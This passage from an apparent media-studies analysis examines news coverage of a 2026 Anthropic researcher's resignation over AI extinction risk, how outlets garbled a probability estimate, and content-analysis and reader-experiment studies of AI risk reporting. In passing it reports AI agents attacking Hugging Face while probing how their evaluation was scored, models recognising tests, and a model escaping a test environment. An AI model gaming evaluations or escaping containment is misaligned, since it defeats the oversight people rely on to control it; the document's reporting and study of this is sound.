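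Axios thought Hubinger's reply made the story far more explosive. Ramkumar had expected that people at Anthropic might distance themselves from Coxon, but a senior scientist publicly agreed with Coxon. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the replies more shocking than the resignation. His headline is unfair to Hubinger, who expressed a fear and didn't threaten anyone. But anyone who thinks that fear has more than a one in ten chance of coming true and keeps working for the company should expect an angry response.

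### One claim in several newsrooms

Coxon's "end of the decade" is a little over four years away, if the decade runs to the end of 2030. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. Coxon was reporting what other people believed, while Hubinger gave his own estimate. A reporter who combines Coxon's date with Hubinger's number gets a chance of more than 10 per cent by 2030, which neither of them claimed.

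The difference is large. If the risk over ten years were exactly 10 per cent and the same every year, it would reach only between 4 and 5 per cent by the end of 2030.

Coxon gave The Wall Street Journal a third date. "By the end of next year things could be out of control already," he said, according to the version of the report carried by To Vima, a Greek news site. That date is for loss of control, and extinction would come later, if at all. Ramkumar distinguished between the two when he explained them on PBS.

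Several outlets repeated the claim in the next two days. Axios published an early report, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and an explainer for newcomers, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon's interview with Anderson Cooper on CNN, and the website Science and Culture quotes a passage from Wired. The entertainment site Comic Sands ran *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

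| Where the claim appeared | Probability | Date | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's thread | "Could" | End of the decade | Coxon, on what the people building AI believe |
| Hubinger's reply | More than 10% | Within the next decade | Hubinger, for himself |
| Wired | More than 10% | Within the next decade | "A senior Anthropic leader" |
| Axios, first report, opening | "Could" | "This decade" | Three researchers together |
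| Axios, explainer, opening | "Non-zero chance" | "In the next decade" | "AI researchers" |
| PBS News Hour | More than 10%, then "roughly 10 percent" | Within a decade, then no date | "We", then Coxon |
| CNN | No risk of extinction "right now" | The present | Coxon, for himself |
| Comic Sands, headline | "Could" | End of the decade | Coxon, for himself |

Wired reported the number most accurately, by quoting Hubinger's sentence. Its headline is less exact because it attributes "crunch time for humanity" to Coxon, who told the magazine he was quoting his colleagues at Anthropic word for word.

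Axios's first sentence attributed the date "this decade" to all three researchers, but the article quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" a few lines later. Its explainer instead understated the risk by calling it a "non-zero chance", which could mean one in a billion, too small a risk for anyone to resign over.

On PBS, Ramkumar replaced Hubinger's "I personally" with "We think", which made one man's estimate sound like a group's view. A few minutes later the presenter, Geoff Bennett, attributed the estimate to Coxon, saying "when he says that there's a roughly 10 percent chance". It's an easy slip to make on air, but Coxon hadn't given that number. NDTV's article *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* made a similar mistake when it quoted Coxon as saying "AI could kill all humans", which were Hubinger's words.

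Comic Sands kept "could" and the date in its headline but cut the words about what the people building AI believe. Coxon plainly shares the fear, so the headline doesn't misrepresent him badly. But it left out the part a reporter could check by asking AI researchers whether they believe what Coxon says they believe. Hubinger and Marks had just said that they held that belief.

IBTimes Australia is not a cautious outlet, but it informed its readers better than PBS informed its viewers about who had said what. Its headline kept the original speaker by writing that "AI builders fear" extinction. It changed "by the end of the decade" to "by 2030", which some readers will take to mean before 2030 starts. The article also included Coxon's statement to Cooper that current models aren't clever enough to outsmart people in the way that would lead to extinction.

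### Headlines, expertise, mechanism and pictures

The headlines mostly matched the articles. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quoted Coxon's own written words, and the line below it described his fear that models "could become too powerful to control". Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, kept an important condition, writing that AI could become extremely dangerous "if developers fail to solve fundamental safety problems".

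Coverage of Coxon's expertise was worse. NDTV reported that he had spent three years at Anthropic, but he had been there for four months and had spent most of the three years at OpenAI. i24NEWS called him a "senior" researcher and a safety researcher, but he had worked on making models more capable. From that work he knew well how fast models were improving and what his colleagues said, but he had less authority on whether anyone could control a superintelligence, which is the problem Hubinger works on.

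Several outlets, including Axios in *Scoop* (2026), also called Coxon a whistleblower. A whistleblower normally exposes hidden wrongdoing, but Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He acknowledged elsewhere that he was revealing no secrets about what AI leaders believe. He worried about what competition would make the company do later.

According to the same Axios interview, Coxon had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so Ramkumar's remark on PBS that Coxon "no longer has skin in the game" was not quite right, though it is hard to see how a call for a ban on better models would make OpenAI's shares worth more.

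Reporters explained the mechanism better than many had in 2015. Bennett told PBS viewers that nobody was describing a chatbot out to kill everybody. Ramkumar said that a system able to reject human commands might decide people "aren't necessary to fulfill their objectives", which is close to the argument from indifference. But i24NEWS wrote of agents "with free will", and the Axios explainer said recent agents had acted "maliciously". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had reported in August that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. This illustrates the researchers' argument better than malice would, because the damage was a by-product of an ordinary goal.

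The pictures had improved most. The Philadelphia Inquirer showed Anthropic's website and logo, Lichtenberg's article had a photograph of the company's chief executive, and Comic Sands used a still of Coxon on CNN. The story involved a real person and a real company, so there was no need to illustrate it with a robot.

### Amodei's essay and the following weeks

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

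The essay prolonged the coverage and gave reporters a proposal to discuss as well as a danger. A Fox News column, which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva republished in Spanish, named the essay as one cause of the coverage. The column also linked to three Fox stories about Amodei, two of which had headlines comparing the competition with China to the Cold War. That comparison presents a rival country as the danger and an arms-control treaty as the remedy.

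When Cooper asked whether he honestly thought AI could kill everyone, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He thought there was some chance of things going wrong, but that it wasn't very high. The year before, he had told Axios there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". The two answers may be consistent, because a very bad outcome need not be extinction. But "not very high" could mean 1 per cent or 20, and Coxon had warned that executives choose their words to the press to sound sensible. Asking Amodei for a figure, and which outcome it referred to, would have settled what he meant.

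*The AI Tipping Point*, the TIME cover story that led to the dispute about Tarbell's funding, is about people in the AI industry who have become more worried. Unlike the magazine's 2023 cover, its title doesn't mention extinction. Coxon had told TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane" when anybody could look up what the chief executives say in public.

Politicians responded quickly but differently. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for other senators. Barack Obama urged Democratic candidates to make AI regulation a central part of their programmes. When asked whether he had any concerns about AI, President Trump said he had none and was more worried about losing to China. Ramkumar told PBS that people on the left and the right were calling for rules, with little agreement on what the rules should be.

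It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman demanding answers about security lapses, especially Hugging Face, but he could have sent that letter even if Coxon had never posted anything.

Coxon was still giving interviews in the second half of September, but by then media columnists were writing about the coverage itself. On 7 October, a month after the resignation, the British magazine Prospect published a long article on the affair for its November issue. The remaining coverage was increasingly an argument about who deserved to be believed.

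### What the critics wanted reporters to ask

The headline of Linehan's (2026) Irish Times column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, appeared above the complaint that coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". Forlini similarly objected that Coxon had left the public anxious and unsure what to do. The thread does contain proposals, including agreements between companies and a possible ban, and a call for researchers to demand different conditions before they continue. But Coxon suggested nothing that ordinary newspaper readers, who don't work at AI companies, could do. Reporters could have filled that gap by explaining which proposals were before Congress and what each would change.

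In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that journalists should have asked harder questions. He describes how CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that would end in extinction and Coxon pointed to the OpenAI hacking incident. Ball thinks CNN should then have asked whether that was all Coxon had. He adds that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number, which Ball says was "plucked out of thin air".

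Both questions were worth asking. Ball goes too far when he adds that probabilities don't work this way, because people reasonably give odds on wars and elections that will happen only once. But someone who gives odds can usually say what they depend on. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 40 per cent chance that nobody can control it, and a 50 per cent chance that it then kills everyone. The overall risk is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 12 per cent. These figures are invented, but real ones would have shown readers where they disagreed with Hubinger. A reader who put the first figure at 10 per cent would get an overall risk of 2 per cent.

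Ball also argues that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators. In his Prospect article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he says reporters assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". His best example is an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight*, in which Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." But Axios quotes Hinton telling CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

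Insiders know what their colleagues fear and how unreleased models behave. Coxon, for instance, told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them. But even people who train models every day have no more experience of a superintelligence than Ball has, so they are weaker witnesses on whether one would wipe people out.

Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of serving the industry. He argued that stories about doom make software look more powerful than it is, make it easier to pass laws that protect the largest companies, and distance executives from their bad decisions. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had accused the company of seeking rules that would suit it. But a company is unlikely to promote itself by having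 a senior employee say it has no plan for controlling its future product. Ball, who is just as hostile to the coverage, thinks Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said.

Bode is also careless about what they said. He writes that Coxon's main concern is that software "has gone sentient" and is thinking of killing everyone. Coxon's thread doesn't claim that AI is conscious, and he told CNN that present models pose no risk of extinction. Bode emphasizes the four months at Anthropic more than the years at OpenAI. He mocks Coxon for praising Trump's dealmaking on Fox News and for agreeing with Trump that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". Those remarks may be a reason to doubt Coxon's political judgment, but they have little bearing on what his colleagues believe about AI.

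Bode wrote on 24 September that "nothing changed", but sixteen days is little time to pass a law. He also ignored the promise to admit outside evaluators, which a company can keep without slowing down.

Gary Marcus, who had taken James Barrat's book seriously in 2013, wrote, "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030," in a post that Science and Culture quotes. He thought a constant focus on the end of the world had made it harder to deal with the harms AI already causes. Coxon had made a weaker claim than the one Marcus denied, saying "could" rather than "is going to". Cooper's programme gave no date when it summed up the interview on X, in a post that The Daily Wire (2026) reproduces. But viewers who heard about death by the end of the decade several times in one evening might well have remembered it as a prediction, so Marcus was right to answer that version.

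The Daily Wire, a conservative site, complained that a "random guy" had appeared as an expert on almost every channel in a single night. The Fox News columnist argued that the reporters themselves had little idea how serious the threat was, and asked how journalists who cover everything from politics to war could be expected to know if people in the industry can't agree. The columnist accepted that the Hugging Face attack made the problem more than theoretical and that some federal regulation seemed necessary, but was not yet seriously worried about extinction.

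The Hugging Face attack was real, and it gave reporters in 2026 firmer evidence than their predecessors had. It shows that a leading company lost track of what its agents were doing, but not that a more capable system would kill everyone. Some reports also made it sound more mysterious than it was. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who notes that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. The staff could have shut the system down if they had been watching. This explanation counts against stories about a machine that has "gone rogue", but it isn't very reassuring, because a company that makes such mistakes with today's models could make them with a more dangerous one.

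A reporter can investigate such mistakes without having a view on superintelligence. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* did some of this by comparing Anthropic's warnings with its conduct over the year. In January Amodei warned of a serious challenge to civilisation. In February the company abandoned one of its safety commitments, and in April a version of its Mythos model escaped from a controlled test environment.

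## What studies of thousands of articles found

Content analyses sort many articles into categories by stated rules and count them. They give a better idea of ordinary coverage than memorable resignations, open letters and magazine covers do, because most articles about AI have nothing to do with those.

Studies of thousands of articles mostly don't support the view, held by many people in the industry, that AI coverage is relentlessly negative, although they do show that worry about AI has grown. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes computer scientists who complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Guardian that the coverage was "sensationalised crap".

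### Thirty years of The New York Times

Eric Horvitz, who had set up the Asilomar panel to calm fears about runaway machines, later helped measure those fears. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than three million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

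Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then rated each paragraph. They scored its relevance to AI from 1 to 5 and its mood from 1 (pessimistic) to 5 (optimistic). They also ticked any hopes or concerns it expressed on a fixed list, which included better healthcare and loss of control. Fast and Horvitz averaged the scores and dropped paragraphs with an average relevance of 3 or less. An article counted as optimistic if its average mood was above 3 and pessimistic if it was below 3. A hope or concern counted if at least one worker ticked it.

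Fast and Horvitz take one of their examples of loss of control from the opening of John Markoff's 2009 article about the Asilomar meeting, where scientists are "impressed and alarmed" and debating limits on research. They don't publish the scores, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the workers give the paragraph 5, 5 and 4 for relevance, which keeps it in the sample, and 2, 2 and 3 for mood, an average of 2.33. One of them ticks "loss of control". The article's only other paragraph in the sample, about a robot that can recharge itself, gets 4, 4 and 3 for mood, an average of 3.67. The article then averages exactly 3, which is neither optimistic nor pessimistic, but it still adds one to the year's total of articles about loss of control.

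The workers saw only the paragraph they were labeling, so the panel's doubts about superintelligence, which Markoff reported later in the article, could not have affected how they labeled his opening.

Fast and Horvitz found that the share of the newspaper's articles mentioning AI rose steeply from late 2009. They note that this followed Markoff's front-page story and a revival of neural networks, but say the cause is unclear. The revival is the more likely cause, since one story in July could hardly have kept reporters writing about AI for the next six years. Over the whole period, there were two to three optimistic articles for every pessimistic one.

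The share of AI articles that expressed worry about loss of control rose to more than three times its 1980s level. Worry about jobs also rose sharply. Complaints that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined.

The tripling started from a small base. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, or fewer than three for every 100 paragraphs, and the one-tick rule probably inflated that number. When Fast and Horvitz checked the rule on another concern, military uses of AI, 19 per cent of the labelled paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two ticks would have removed those mistakes but missed 41 per cent of the real cases. If loss of control had the same error rate, about 187 of the 231 mentions would be genuine. The upward trend is more reliable than the total because the same rule applied in every year.

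Another weakness is that all of this evidence comes from one newspaper. Fast and Horvitz partly addressed this by training software on the workers' labels and running it on Reddit posts, where talk of losing control of AI followed a similar course between 2010 and 2015.

### Positive on average, but getting darker

In 2020, Garvey and Maskal tested the industry's complaint that the press was biased against AI. They used software to score the emotional tone of news about AI and found no support for the complaint. Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used automated methods to study 3,098 articles published over 11 years by four American and British outlets. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, they reported that coverage had become more critical over time.

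These findings are compatible because the tone of coverage can be positive on average while becoming less positive over time. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, it could fall from 0.3 to 0.1 in six years and still be positive throughout.

The methods also measure different things. Software that scores emotional words can wrongly rate "AI beats doctors at spotting deadly tumours" as negative and "a brilliant machine could easily outwit its makers" as positive. Fast and Horvitz paid people to judge optimism because ordinary sentiment analysis doesn't capture it. Nguyen and Hekman measured tone too, but they also used word lists to find references to risks, which an article can mention in neutral language. The risks they linked to particular kinds of story were surveillance, biased data, cybercrime and cyberwar, and false information. Extinction isn't among them, so their result is better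 evidence of growing concern about present harms than of growing fear of superintelligence.

Some of the increase in negative AI coverage may be unrelated to AI. According to *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, headlines in popular American outlets became more negative on all subjects between 2000 and 2019, and more of them expressed fear. Researchers need to subtract that general trend before they attribute the change in AI coverage to the technology or the people who warn about it.

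### Who gets quoted

Campaigners were not the main sources for AI coverage in 2018, which suggests they had not captured it. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute, a centre for research on journalism at Oxford, studied eight months of that year's AI coverage in mainstream British outlets for their report *An Industry-Led Debate*. Companies' products and announcements dominated the 760 articles, and about a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* makes the related complaint that reporters often take claims about what AI can do or might soon do at face value.

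The British study covers less than a year in one country, well before ChatGPT. In 2018 an industry source usually had a product to promote, but in May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Coverage that relies on industry sources can therefore turn from cheerful to frightening within a few years, even if reporters keep calling the same kinds of people.

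The group that shapes the coverage is also small. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, review earlier research, including a study of 30 years of American and British news in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the space given to such experts. Only 6 per cent of the experts were women. The paper also reports that Cade Metz of The New York Times wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in Nguyen and Hekman's sample, or over 6 per cent. This helps to explain why researchers cared so much about what Metz thought of them.

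### The year around ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release with articles from the six months after it, up to 31 May 2023. The 5,846 articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. The researchers left out The New York Times and The Washington Post, which require subscriptions.

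Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label "frames" in every sentence that mentioned AI. A frame in this linguistic sense is a small scene with roles to fill, and is unrelated to the frame of a whole story. The word "warning", for example, calls up a scene with a speaker and a topic. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the artists are the speakers and the use of the images is the topic. The researchers chose the frames that involve danger, including risk, deception, weapons and crime, and counted them.

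The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, while the number of articles about AI rose from 132 a month to 842. (The paper's abstract calls the rise in articles tenfold, but its own figures give a little over sixfold.) The sites therefore went from about 50 articles a month that mentioned danger to about 377. If the share had stayed the same, there would still have been about 317, so most of the increase came from the growth in coverage of AI.

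Longer discussions of AI could explain some of the increase in the share. Articles after the release mentioned AI 11.8 times on average, up from 8.8, so each had more chances to include a danger frame. But danger frames also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of all frames, which longer discussions can't explain.

Two people then read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 and 31 per cent of the sentences from before ChatGPT, and in 64 and 67.5 per cent of those from afterwards. In many of the earlier sentences, AI was neutral or helped to fight the danger. Concern about particular uses, such as fraud and cheating in exams, contributed most to the change. Broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 per cent of the danger sentences. That group presumably includes bare references to AI as a threat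 to humanity, as well as much vaguer remarks about "AI risks".

It is hard to say how much of this ChatGPT caused, because the last ten weeks of the study include the pause letter, Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, Hinton's departure from Google and, just before the end, the 22-word statement on extinction. Warnings tripled as a share of all frames, as one would expect when famous people publish warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to have established a cause, and a month-by-month count would help to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the public warnings. They also found the articles through Google searches, which may favour recent stories and so exaggerate the growth.

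By contrast, the share of sentences that treated AI as something that thinks or speaks fell from 3.2 to 2.3 per cent, even though chatbots had made such language more tempting. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) still found "human-like" among the frames in British news about generative AI, which produces text and images. The same news called the technology revolutionary, as British papers had earlier called big data.

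Researchers are also still studying coverage from before the boom. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analysed 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, the sort of newspapers that Ryazanov and colleagues left out. A sample this small can be read more closely, but it would contain very few articles about a rare subject such as extinction.

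### How many articles mention extinction

The most direct evidence comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, for which Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the articles that described effects of AI, summarised each harm they mentioned in one sentence and sorted the summaries by type. It found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles. An article that mentions several types of harm counts towards each of them.

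| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk comes up in 7.2 per cent of the articles that report harms, or about 2.8 per cent of all 42,853 articles about AI.

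Even 7.2 per cent is probably a little high. Allaham and his co-authors tested GPT-4o on harms they had sorted by hand, 38 of which were existential. It found 95 per cent of those, but a quarter of the harms it labelled existential belonged in other categories. If the same error rates held for whole articles, the true share would be about 5.7 per cent. The instructions in the paper's appendix also mistakenly define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness, in words that match the entry for ethics. If GPT-4o received the same text, it must have classified harms by the category's name rather than its definition.

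About 9 per cent of the harm-reporting articles in Europe and the Middle East covered existential risk, compared with 6.7 per cent in North America. The share was lowest in Africa. The collection includes only English-language articles, so 87 per cent of the European ones come from Britain and Ireland and 92 per cent of the Middle Eastern ones come from Israel. It has none from Latin America.

A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), sorted 12,385 articles from six countries by type of risk, using a list that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had compiled from 56 earlier lists. Coverage of economic harm, misuse and system safety differed considerably between countries.

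| Country | Articles | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | System safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 18.9% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 21.4% |
| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 18.4% |

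The last column includes loss of control, but it also covers any machine that pursues its own goals, has dangerous abilities, or is merely unreliable or hard to understand, such as a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. A fifth of American articles about AI harms fall into this category, but the paper gives no separate figure for those that discuss extinction. The figures for the smaller countries also depend heavily on single outlets. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71 per cent of the Israeli articles and the Daily Maverick 72 per cent of the South African ones.

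Neither study shows how the share changed from month to month, and an average over almost three years hides the weeks in spring 2023 when newspaper readers could hardly avoid the subject. Both collections stop in October 2024, before *AI 2027*, MIRI's book and the headlines about Jacob Coxon. A count for September 2026 would surely be higher, though one month of extinction headlines might still have little effect on a figure for the whole year.

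Article counts also give a magazine cover and a passing remark the same weight, as Brigitte Nerlich's search of the British press did.

### Left and right

Both studies by Allaham and his co-authors used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to group outlets by politics. Across the 27 countries, they found existential risk in 9.1 per cent of harm-reporting articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8 per cent from left-wing ones. The gap is modest, and some of the subgroups behind it are tiny. In Oceania the right-wing figure is 23.1 per cent, the highest anywhere, but the percentages given for those outlets are consistent with a total of only 13 articles, three of them about existential risk.

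In the American part of the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues found that right-wing and left-wing outlets differed most clearly in what they wrote about system safety. Right-wing outlets tended to describe AI that might wipe out humanity or escape human control. Left-wing outlets wrote more about systems that don't work well enough, describing ChatGPT's safeguards, for example, as crude and easy to break.

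The two sides also differed in how often they covered other risks. Malicious use appeared in 43.1 per cent of right-wing articles and 36.2 per cent of left-wing ones, while economic, social and environmental harm appeared in 25.7 and 36.7 per cent respectively. The right-wing group makes up less than 6 per cent of the American sample, and one of its largest contributors is NewsBusters, a site devoted to exposing liberal bias in the media.

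Publishing more articles about extinction doesn't make right-wing outlets more hostile to AI overall. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* covers 7,840 American articles, published from May 2019 to May 2021 according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023). Liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative ones, mainly because they worried more that it would magnify social biases. The tone of AI coverage also became more negative after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, which had no direct connection to AI.

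British findings are also mixed. The Reuters Institute's 2018 report found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and national security, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins studied 671 headlines from the first five months of 2023 and found no strong polarisation. Headlines are limited evidence, but even after the pause letter appeared in those months, the subject had not yet obviously divided British newspapers along party lines.

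### Two articles in one category

Articles counted in the same category can contradict each other. In the American sample, 36.1 per cent of right-wing articles and 24.9 per cent of left-wing ones mentioned discrimination or toxic content. The right-wing articles included complaints that AI was biased against conservatives, while the left-wing ones described mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour.

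Reviews of MIRI's book would likewise all count as articles about existential risk, whether they accepted or rejected its argument. So would both accurate and garbled reports of the AI Impacts survey.

None of these studies compared articles with the letters, papers or interviews they reported, so they can't show which articles described their sources accurately. Fast and Horvitz's workers could tell that Markoff's paragraph was about loss of control, but not whether the Asilomar panel had really debated limits on research.

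The pause letter of March 2023 would be a good place to start because it is short and public, and many outlets covered it in the same week. Researchers could draw 400 of those articles at random and ask two people to compare each one with the letter on whether the proposal was a pause or a ban, which systems it would cover and how long it would last. A sample of that size would estimate the share of inaccurate articles to within about five percentage points. Articles based on interviews would be much harder to check, because usually only the reporter has the recording.

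## What experiments on readers found

Article counts show what newspapers print, but not how it affects readers. Researchers have tried to find out by showing people headlines, articles or videos and questioning them afterwards, and pollsters have surveyed the public during waves of coverage. One of the main things these studies can test is the complaint that stories about extinction draw attention away from present harms.

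### The distraction claim

The journal Nature made that complaint in an editorial in June 2023, a month after the 22-word statement on extinction. The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes the editorial at length in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). Nature's editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They also argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it attracts investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

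Natasha Lennard (2026) made the case again in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. She found the timing suspicious because Americans of different political views were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms just as executives began to talk about the end of humanity. She argued that even a sincere warning can be "highly convenient" for a company if people discuss a future machine instead of what the company is doing now. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligence the "ultimate accountability sink" for this reason.

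This combines three claims. The first is that readers may worry less about discrimination or job loss after reading about extinction. The second is that one story can take the place of another in the news. Ball complains that in September 2026 reporters ignored critics of the industry or put them in a "sceptics box". The third is that concern about extinction can take up legislators' time. A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and terrorist content, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

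Price replies that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he thinks an acceptable risk of extinction would have to be lower still. This is a good reason to give extinction some attention. But Price concedes that time and money are limited, and we can't tell from his principle whether attention to extinction reduces attention to anything else.

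*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. For example, such talk would have to cause hype and investment, which would then have to cause the distraction. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. The paper grants that executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves may well distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

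### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about readers in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on record before collecting the data. They published the results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

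Participants in the first group saw five headlines with opening lines about catastrophic risk. A second group saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not vary with the topic.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing 69 hypotheses. Without that adjustment, three or four of the hypotheses would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, even if the headlines had no effect.

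| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | +0.28* (scale of 1 to 5) | | +0.25* (1 to 5), +0.31 (1 to 10) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | +0.18* (1 to 5) | | +0.12 (1 to 5), +0.14 (1 to 10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | | +0.36 (1 to 10) | +0.07 (1 to 10) |
| Impact of immediate harms | | −0.42 (1 to 10) | +0.11 (1 to 10) |

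The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is negative, and it just misses significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05. The larger Study 3 found a slight change in the opposite direction.

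Unlike Study 2, Study 3 had no British participants, and its participants rated every statement rather than one of each kind. The fall in Study 2 was probably due to chance, but these differences in design leave some doubt. The p-values from Study 3 alone suggest that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely for any of the three ratings of immediate harms.

In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is hard to take literally if one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. This suggests that people use such scales loosely.

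The results show no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a little weaker than what the title suggests. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

A rating scale also can't show how people divide limited attention. Someone can rate both extinction and biased software nine out of ten, but may have only one evening to read about them and write only one letter to a senator. Asking people to rank the dangers would force them to choose. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings in the first two studies, but they judged the distraction claim by the ratings.

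### Newsrooms and legislators

The experiments did not test the other two claims, because they involved no decisions by editors or legislators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people who treat AI as human, likewise treats the result as evidence against the distraction of individuals, but considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation an open question.

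Extinction accounted for only about 7 per cent of the articles that reported any AI harm up to October 2024. It can't have displaced much coverage of other harms over the whole period, though it could have done so for a week or two at a time. Counting articles about discrimination, surveillance and fraud in the weeks before and after Coxon's posts would test whether this happened in September 2026. A fall in their number, not just their share, would support the claim about newsrooms.

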